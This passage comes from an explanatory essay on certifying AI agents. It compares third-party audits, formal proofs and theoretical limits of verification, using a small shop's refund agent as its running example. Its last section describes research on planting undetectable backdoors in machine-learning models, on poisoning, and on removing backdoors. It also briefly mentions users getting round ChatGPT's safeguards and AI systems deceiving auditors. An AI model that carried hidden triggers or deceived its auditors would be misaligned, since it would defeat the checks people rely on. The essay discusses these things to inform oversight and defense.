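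The shop could not afford such sums. However, many businesses could rely on one audit of the developer, as with composite evaluation. But Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only use somebody else's model, so the shop would still need a separate test of its own agent. It might turn to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to an announcement by the audit firm Schellman (2026), certification involves thousands of simulated attacks, and testers repeat their checks every quarter.

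For the developer, delay may matter more than the fee. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a successor could arrive before a level 2 audit of one model had finished. Supporters of company-wide, continuing audits can argue that this favors their approach, because auditors who already know the company's staff, records and methods do not have to start again with every release.

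Secrecy is harder to deal with. Auditors with deep access could leak trade secrets, and a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a small team studies a rival's confidential documents in a sealed-off data room and takes no part in commercial decisions. Auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises and devices, or divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried a technical method, a protected computing environment in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

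These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but don't settle what auditors need to see. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, quotes a person familiar with past negotiations who called this a key sticking point. Information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

### Who pays the auditors, and who are they?

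Auditors have a reason to please the developer if it pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They think making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract. In other professions, independence rules often treat a client as a threat once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, many specialist AI auditors would exceed that limit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, and at level 3 they would not let the developer pay at all.

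They also propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials. It would restore a role similar to that of the certification body in the French and German schemes.

Finding enough auditors would take time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. They suggest training academics, setting up an accreditation programme, and letting large professional firms hire specialists as subcontractors. They think broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable, but accept that evaluators could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level. Rapid growth would also bring in inexperienced auditors, which is a problem because the proposal relies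 heavily on auditors' judgement.

Several authors have an interest in the outcome. Their employers include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which certifies agents under AIUC-1 and sells insurance for them. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, that company also helped fund AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits.

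The paper lists these affiliations on its first page, and some of its proposals would restrict the authors' employers. Auditors would have to disclose their finances and wait before moving to or from a developer, and people from outside both industries would have significant representation on the supervising board. The argument that a company should not assess its own work also holds regardless of who makes it. The authors' interests matter more for their practical estimates, so readers have reason to be cautious about how much auditing the authors recommend and how soon they think it will be possible, especially since their date for level 2 has passed.

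### What developers have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. American regulators already place resident inspectors in the largest banks and in nuclear plants, although those inspectors have legal authority.

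Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind with METR on 15 October. According to CNA, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on similar risks.

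Anthropic chose METR as the evaluator and set the outer limits of its access. METR can assess risks, incidents and the company's practices within those limits, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information.

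This goes well beyond level 1. It is not level 3, because Brundage and colleagues count the architecture as part of white-box access and require that auditors can examine anything. Whether it is level 2 depends on what METR does with its access, for instance whether it repeats a sample of Anthropic's tests and confirms that the models it examined are the ones customers use.

Team size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He writes that they will receive as many documents as the employees do and will spend most of their time keeping up. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, but objects to treating a pilot as a full audit.

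METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. The lowest tier falls short of Anthropic's own standard, which says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions.

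The independence of Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is in question. Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture to the role, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that the two firms already run a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

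OpenAI was further behind in October. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva, quoted the company as saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had not yet said who would set the scope or what the assessors would see. OpenAI had also just dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, embedded evaluators need employees to feel free to talk to them, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

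### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended."

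That wording leaves most of the scope to the developer, which designs the controls and decides what they are for. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as the company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, and that the companies will meet to agree on standards. In October, it was still undecided how much access auditors would get and who would pay them.

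Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms in part as "police yourselves". In November Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, said the deal had a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her question is fair, though she runs Schellman, which sells such audits. Brundage and colleagues want a supervising board to fill the same gap.

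State laws could give audits more force. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so developers would no longer choose whether and how often to have one. Stan reported in September that California had passed SB 813 to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The 2025 text of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency. Certification and enrolment would make it harder for developers to pick a friendly but unqualified auditor.

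Even when an audit is compulsory, the developer may largely write its scope. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares auditors under the state laws to accounting firms that investigate safety protocols and legal compliance. But accountants check a company against detailed rules that others wrote. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in the AI laws of early 2026, which mostly required developers to have a policy of some kind. If the policy is vague, an auditor can confirm that the developer followed it and still learn little about the risk.

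Access matters just as much. Auditors can find out whether the policy works in practice if they are allowed to question staff and test unreleased models. With only prepared documents, they have to rely mostly on the developer's claims.

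## The case for mathematical proof

A formal proof covers every input in scope, and its advocates add that a buyer can recheck it without trusting the developer or the auditor.

Suppose the shop's payment software must send a refund only if the amount is at most 200 euros or the staff database contains a signed approval for that refund. Testers could try 199, 200 and 201 euros and several thousand other amounts, but a proof can cover every amount with two cases. If the amount is 200 euros or less, the refund meets the requirement without an approval. If it is more, the software reaches the payment instruction only after finding a signed approval, so the refund also meets the requirement. This holds whatever the customer wrote and however the language model interpreted it.

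Extra time doesn't help an attacker break a proved property unless one of the proof's assumptions is false. When a system has only been tested, attackers who spend longer than the testers did may find an input that the testers missed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT to illustrate this weakness. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its public release.

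### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Long proofs on paper often contain mistakes, so people write proofs about software in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a small program checks them. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. This checking is mechanical, even though finding a proof may take years of ingenuity. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand the checker but not the proof.

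A proof can therefore come from anyone, including a company with an interest in the result or an AI system that nobody trusts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's Claude model. His proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the checker on it and a day later expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

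Checkers can have bugs too. Programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in two versions. No checker can verify that the theorem is the one people wanted, so somebody has to read its statement. For a program, that means reading the specification.

### What the seL4 team proved

The best-known proof about a widely useful program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can damage anything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it small by moving as much as possible out of the kernel. Carmakers and defence agencies now use it. An Australian team completed the central proof in July 2009 and extended it afterwards (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an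 OS Microkernel*).

The team worked with four descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what it should do, a detailed design, the program in the language C, and the binary code that the processor runs. They showed that each description allows only behaviour that the one above it also allows. If *B* stands for the set of possible behaviours, then

*B*(binary) ⊆ *B*(C program) ⊆ *B*(design) ⊆ *B*(specification).

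The proof is useful because any property that holds for every behaviour in the specification also holds for the running kernel. One such property is integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without authorisation. The team proved integrity for the short specification in 7.4 person-months and estimates that proving it directly for the C program would have taken about ten times as long.

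Confidentiality was harder to prove, at 40.7 person-months, because it concerns pairs of runs. A secret stays confidential if changing it changes nothing an outsider can observe. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to pick either of two waiting programs. An implementation that picks based on the secret would meet the specification but still leak the secret. The team therefore had to remove such free choices from the specification first, which took almost half of the time.

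### What the proof cost

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that the original proof took 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or more than 20 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

Designing and programming the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The correctness proof took 20.5, of which 9 went into reusable tools and about 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. They calculated that the kernel and proof together cost $362 per line of code. The industry's rule of thumb for the sixth of the seven Common Criteria levels was $1,000 per line, so they considered the proof cheap for what it delivered. This compares a single project with a rule of thumb, but it undermines the idea that proof must cost far more than a thorough conventional evaluation.

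The proof of the C program also revealed 144 defects in it. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed 16 others before that proof began in earnest.

Size is the main obstacle to repeating this elsewhere. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. If the modules hardly depend on one another, splitting a specification of size *n* into *k* equal modules can reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*, so ten modules would need a tenth of the work. But the parts of a microkernel depend on one another a great deal. Heiser thinks so much manual effort makes sense only for something that many products can reuse.

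### What the proof assumes

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply to a real machine:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) are correct. Other processor types need a similar amount.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and puts it into a correct initial state.
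- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and this management does not affect its other behaviour.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or do not misbehave.
- The team identified every condition that the kernel must meet for its own memory access to work normally. The checker does not force this list to be complete.
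- For confidentiality only, the model contains every channel through which information could leak.

The foundation knows the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, so the confidentiality theorem applies only to the channels in the model. The foundation also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and that the checker handled this proof correctly, but it considers an error in either much less likely than a false assumption about the machine.

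Like a certificate, the proof applies to particular configurations. Heiser notes that it covers seL4 on a single processor core, although work on multicore versions is under way. The foundation, which has an interest in seL4's reputation, reports in *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while defects have appeared in the unverified parts.

### A certificate for an AI system

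A kernel has a precise specification and runs in a fairly simple environment. Dalrymple and colleagues want comparable guarantees for AI systems, whose effects depend on people, companies and physical surroundings. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment;
- a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects;
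- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

A proof needs the world model because people usually care about outcomes, and a system's outputs are only instructions. The payment software may send the bank a correct instruction to refund 150 euros, lose the connection, and send it again, so that the customer receives 300. A proof that each output is correct would not rule this out. A world model that includes lost connections would show that one refund can lead to two payments.

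Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to include too much rather than too little. It can list the things a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then check all of them. For the refund agent, the world model could allow customers to send any text and the language model to request any payment. A certificate would then state that, in every situation the world model allows, no refund above 200 euros leaves the shop's account without a signed approval. Nobody would have to understand the language model's weights, because the guarantee would come from the software around it.

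The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. For many purposes, it would be enough to prove that the probability of harm is below a small limit. Engineers of other dangerous systems already work with such limits.

A guarantee also has to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, then according to Dalrymple and colleagues we should expect the system to meet the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and each email counts as a step, the guaranteed probability is about 90 per cent after 1,000 emails and about 37 per cent after 10,000. The proof is still valid, but a shop that handles many emails would need a much more accurate model.

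### Degrees of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component separately. The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee to a proof that people can read.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Standard tests, with results that others can audit and compare |
| 3 | Test templates filled in with random values |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that uses only the system's outputs |
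| 5 | The same kind of search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same coverage, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a calculation of how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can put at zero within the world model |
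| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to understand and check |

They regard levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They consider a machine-checked proof at level 9 sufficient because people can rely on the checker. Fixed-time audits mostly use methods from levels 1 to 5, and spending more days on those methods does not produce a level 9 result.

The scale for world models goes from 0 to 5. At level 1, developers use a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 someone has proved that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The scale for specifications goes from 0 to 7. Level 2 is an instruction in ordinary language that another AI system interprets, and level 3 is a hand-written formal rule for a limited property.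 Level 7 would capture everything people might want in any context.

The refund limit needs only a level 3 specification, but "never mislead a customer" would need one at a much higher level, and critics doubt that anyone can write it. Buyers would have to read all three grades together, because even a perfect proof is of little use if it is about an unreliable simulator.

### Designing systems so that someone can prove them safe

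Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest building a different kind of system rather than trying to prove something about an existing language model. They expect neural networks to discover useful methods and write programs, but they think the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy for proof. An AI system would turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and supply a proof with it.

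Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets the recipient's rules, and the recipient's computer runs the program only if the proof passes a check. They would extend this to physical devices. A machine that makes DNA would not fill an order without a proof of safety, and the chips that run AI systems would not run programs without one. People would keep control of the specification, and AI systems would help them find gaps in it.

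The argument for such a strict regime is that an AI system, however intelligent it is, cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem, though it may deceive an auditor or find an attack that no tester imagined. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that proof is the only way to control machines much more capable than people. Proof provides that control only if the hardware also behaves as specified and the rules forbid the right things. They also have not shown that ordinary code could replace a language model at a task like answering complaints. Their approach is easier to accept for the devices and programs through which an AI system acts. The shop, for example, could keep its language model and have the payment software refuse any request that breaks the rule.

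### AI systems that write the proofs

In 2023 this programme depended on a forecast that AI would soon write proofs quickly and in large numbers. Much of that forecast has since come true for conventional software. In November 2025 the agent in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) could prove 30.9 per cent of a set of lemmas (intermediate steps of a proof) taken from programs. In May 2026 Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its Aleph agent had solved 94 per cent of VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 tasks from real software, and all of another benchmark, Verina. Logical Intelligence sells Aleph, though it reports that Verina's creators confirmed the Verina score. The tests differ, so the percentages do not measure progress exactly.

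Results on whole projects are more informative. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety component of Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains. According to Lean FRO (2026), he produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days and estimated that the work would have taken him five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers guided Claude Code and reviewed its work but wrote no formal proofs themselves. However, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) includes a theorem from seL4 that language models kept failing to prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the checker.

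Cryptographic libraries are good candidates for formal proof because many products use them and public standards describe what they should compute. CryptoProver, the system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), generated the internal specifications and proofs for a full verification in 11.4 hours without changing the code that runs. The recorded model fees were $466.99, which excludes the work of the people who supplied the top-level requirements and a library of trusted mathematical facts. Microsoft has AI agents write proofs for parts of its SymCrypt library. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Lean checks these proofs, and the team reviews and tests the translation of each published standard into a formal specification.

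The largest of these projects verified the encryption library of Signal, the messaging app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a team at Google DeepMind and its AI agents verified the library's binary code. The agents first described the processor's instructions in Lean. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines on the cryptography and 5.3 million to show that the binary code conforms to it. The total is more than 30 times the length of the original seL4 proof, although length is a poor measure of difficulty when machines do the writing. The agents flagged one per cent of the code for people to review. The team spent most of its effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove."

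Proofs may also become easier to maintain. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but a newer version of the proof tool no longer accepted the proof. He expected the repair to take several days, which he did not have, so he gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells such tools, but his problem is common among people who maintain old proofs.

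### Assumptions and scope

A buyer has to read a proof's assumptions as carefully as an audit's scope, because an attacker can exploit anything the proof or audit leaves out. Auditors may have missed the one request within their scope that breaks the payment software, while a proof covering the same requests shows that none of them can break it, provided its assumptions hold. But testers work with the real product and may notice a faulty chip or a boot program that loads the wrong file, problems that a proof assumes don't exist. seL4's developers therefore run hundreds of tests after every change to the code and test the unproved machine interfaces especially heavily.

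A laboratory can stop an audit after 25 days and report what it found, but a team that stops halfway through a proof does not have the theorem the customer wanted, though it may have useful results about some components. Nobody can safely promise a completion date for a new kind of proof, although AI may make the work more predictable. Once finished, a proof does not need to be repeated until the code, the specification or the tools change. Small optimisations to seL4 that took a day to program took two or three days to verify. After each change, a program reruns the proofs and identifies the parts that people must repair, whereas an auditor has to judge which old tests are still valid.

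Certification schemes give proof only partial credit. The highest level of Common Criteria requires formal models down to the design, but only an informal comparison between the design and the program. seL4's proofs go further, yet the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* acknowledges that they do not meet every requirement, since evaluators also look at things like testing and maintenance. A draft standard for operating systems under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now accepts formal proof as a way to reduce risk. June Andronick, who heads the foundation and a company that sells verification services, proposed the change. She explains in *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that without it, makers of a proven system would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as results from a memory-error scanner.

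Proving the refund agent's 200-euro limit would probably fit within the time budget, because the payment software is small and the rule is exact. The laboratory could then spend most of its time on the bank connection, the staff accounts and the emails in which the agent might mislead a customer.

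## The case that open-ended behaviour cannot be certified

A proof can cover the payment software, but sceptics doubt that one can cover the agent's conversations with customers. Their theoretical case rests on computer science theorems, so they do not expect better tools or bigger budgets to overcome it. The theorems apply only to exactly defined properties, so suppose for now that the shop has a complete definition of a misleading reply.

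### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. "It never misleads a customer" is such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether its code contains the word *refund*, which a simple search can check.

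No checker can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it will ever mislead a customer. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program *P*, we could build an agent that runs *P* silently and then, if *P* finishes, sends a customer a false statement. This agent would mislead a customer if and only if *P* finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether *P* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

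Rice's theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory and that a checker must give a correct yes or no about all of them. People can still prove something about one program, as the seL4 team did, or build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

### Checking a neural network

A trained network of fixed size gives its answer after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. A complete check is possible in principle but may take far too long.

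Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied this problem for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The user describes the permitted inputs and forbidden outputs with linear inequalities, such as "the second output is at least 5", and a checking tool must determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete.

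Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check. Here, anyone with a suspicious input can run the network on it. But no known method finds a solution fast in every case, where "fast" means that the time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all of them, including scheduling and routing problems that people have worked on for decades. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this assumption, which is written P ≠ NP.

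The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has *n* conditions, and each condition lists three statements, at least one of which must be true. Write 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. For a condition with statements *q₁*, *q₂* and *q₃*, a ReLU unit helps to compute

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q₁* + *q₂* + *q₃*)).

The result is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results, and the total reaches *n* only if every condition holds. A tool that could quickly determine whether the output can reach *n* could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, and puzzles of this type are NP-complete.

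Later work repaired and strengthened the result. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied the missing proof that an offending input never needs so many digits that it can't be written down in a reasonable time. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer, so developers cannot avoid it just by using fewer layers.

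Language models are transformers, a more complicated kind of network. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the problem of deciding whether any text makes a simplified transformer give a particular answer. With no limit on the length of the text or the precision of the numbers, no procedure can decide this for every such transformer. With a limit on length, a procedure exists, but the problem is NP-hard. A procedure also exists if each number is stored in a fixed number of bits, as in real computers, but the problem is then NEXPTIME-hard, so no fast method can solve every case, even if P = NP.

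### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, combines results like these into a general argument against certifying AI systems. Agarwal calls a system aligned if it scores high enough on a stated objective over all possible inputs. Ideally, a certifier would be sound (no bad system passes), complete (no good system fails) and fast.

Agarwal argues that no certifier can be all three at once, and supports this with two theorems. One concerns computation and relies on Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness result. The other concerns information. A fast certifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems can agree on all of them although only one is aligned. Agarwal acknowledges that the components are well known and claims credit for combining them and measuring the remaining gap. *The Unverifiability of Artificial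 General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI systems modelled as general computer programs.

A certifier can combine any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Katz and colleagues' tool is sound and complete in theory, but it can take exponentially long. Other tools are sound and fast but leave some good systems uncertified. In Agarwal's experiment with a tiny network, one of them certified up to 49 per cent of the region of interest and gave no verdict on 64 per cent or more. That network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have lacked the property in part of the region. A certifier that passes every system is complete and fast but worthless. Agarwal also counts benchmark scores and simulated attacks as complete and fast but not sound, because a system can do well on them and still be unsafe.

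### Nine questions about a threshold

Agarwal illustrates the argument with a system that contains a single number, θ, between 0 and 1. Given an input *x* in the same range, the system outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It must output 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, so it passes if θ is at most 0.05.

A system with θ = 0.04 should pass and one with θ = 0.06 should fail, but their answers differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. If a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both systems answer 1 every time. A sound tester cannot pass the bad system, so must refuse the good one too. Every system that meets the requirement gives the same nine answers, so the tester would have to refuse them all.

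The general bound follows from counting gaps. If a tester fixes *n* questions in advance, they divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps, at least one of which is 1/(*n* + 1) wide or wider. Now put the pass mark in the middle of that gap. The tester cannot distinguish systems whose θ lies just below the pass mark from those just above it, and so must refuse good systems along a stretch of at least

1/(2(*n* + 1)).

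For nine questions this is 1/20, or 0.05, and for 99 it is 0.005. More questions shorten the stretch but never reduce it to zero.

This calculation assumes an opponent can choose the pass mark after seeing the questions. A real tester knows the pass mark beforehand and can ask about *x* = 0.05. If the answer is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system passes. If the answer is 0, θ is 0.05 or more. One question therefore gives the right verdict unless θ is exactly 0.05, in which case the tester would refuse a good system.

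Even when an opponent chooses the pass mark, a tester can do better by choosing each question after seeing the last answer. Each answer can halve the range in which θ may lie, so nine questions can narrow it to a width of 1/512. The range of wrongly refused systems can then be as small as 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Agarwal states the larger bound for any tester that uses no randomness, but the proof covers only questions fixed in advance.

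These shortcuts depend on the example being simple. All its bad answers lie in one known place, but nobody knows in the same way which emails might lead the refund agent to mislead a customer. Agarwal's broader point therefore still applies to testing language models. For any list of test emails, another agent could answer all of them in the same way and mislead a customer whose email isn't on the list.

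### How much the argument proves

The threshold system has a much bigger weakness as an illustration. Anyone who can read θ can compare it with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal claims that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without a question between them, but this is true only if the tester cannot look inside. Agarwal's own definition gives the certifier the whole system, whereas the proof about information assumes that the certifier learns only from the answers to its questions. The proof therefore applies only to black-box testing.

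Reading a real network's weights is not enough to predict its behaviour, so a checker has to do the kind of computation that Katz and colleagues proved hard. The case against white-box examination therefore depends on worst-case theorems about computation. These show that no fast method works for every network, but a particular network may still be easy to check.

Katz and colleagues showed in the same paper that an NP-complete problem can have many manageable cases. They examined 45 networks from an early prototype of a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which can be on or off, so a naive check might have had to consider 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their tool could rule out most of these without checking them individually. It established one property for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days of computing and ran out of time on the other four.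 On another property, it found an error that the developers planned to correct by retraining. The tool used rounded arithmetic, so even its positive results were not fully guaranteed, and the networks took only five numbers as input.

Agarwal also concedes that language models in use have a limited context (the amount of text they can take in at once) and limited numerical precision. They are not general computers in the sense that Rice's theorem requires, so only the hardness result applies to them. Their possible inputs are finite in number, but there are too many to test them all. A model that distinguishes 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10⁴⁷ different messages of only ten fragments.

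*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses Agarwal's preprint and several hardness results to support the claim in its title, but accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The hardness results alone do not establish the broader claim, because a developer needs only one useful system and a proof about it, rather than a method that works for every system. The developer can also choose a design that makes the proof easier.

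### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The sceptics have an argument from cryptography that does not depend on unusually difficult cases. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets the person who planted it control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that orders a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier then sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's tests on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor.

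Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a supplier can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test. Their black-box result, for testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures. Without the secret key, testers could not find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, even if they can query both. Such a backdoor can also survive further training by the customer.

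The white-box result is more surprising, because testers cannot tell an altered model from an unaltered one even when they have the weights and the training data. The result covers only two training methods, random Fourier features and a method for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. For random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the ReLU networks, it assumes that no efficient method can find a hidden group of fully interconnected points in a large random network. Both assumptions are unproven, though cryptographers widely rely on assumptions of this sort. Nobody has shown that the white-box result extends to large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

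Where the white-box result applies, an efficient certifier cannot reliably tell robust classifiers from backdoored ones. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, whose answers do not change when somebody alters the input slightly. If a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, there are also classifiers that look the same but that a slight alteration can fool on every input. An efficient certifier that passed the robust classifiers would pass these too, so to be sound it would have to refuse nearly all the robust ones as well.

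The adversary in these results controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an outsider who can only slip wrongly labelled examples into the training data is in a weaker position. The model must learn from those labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the result does not help anyone discover whether a model has a backdoor.

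How much these results matter to the refund shop therefore depends on the threat model. The shop's certificate might cover only attacks by customers who send emails, which would put a backdoor planted by the model's developer out of scope. If the shop also wants protection against the developer, tests of the finished model may not provide it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing any backdoors from a model without first checking for them to washing hands without first looking for germs.

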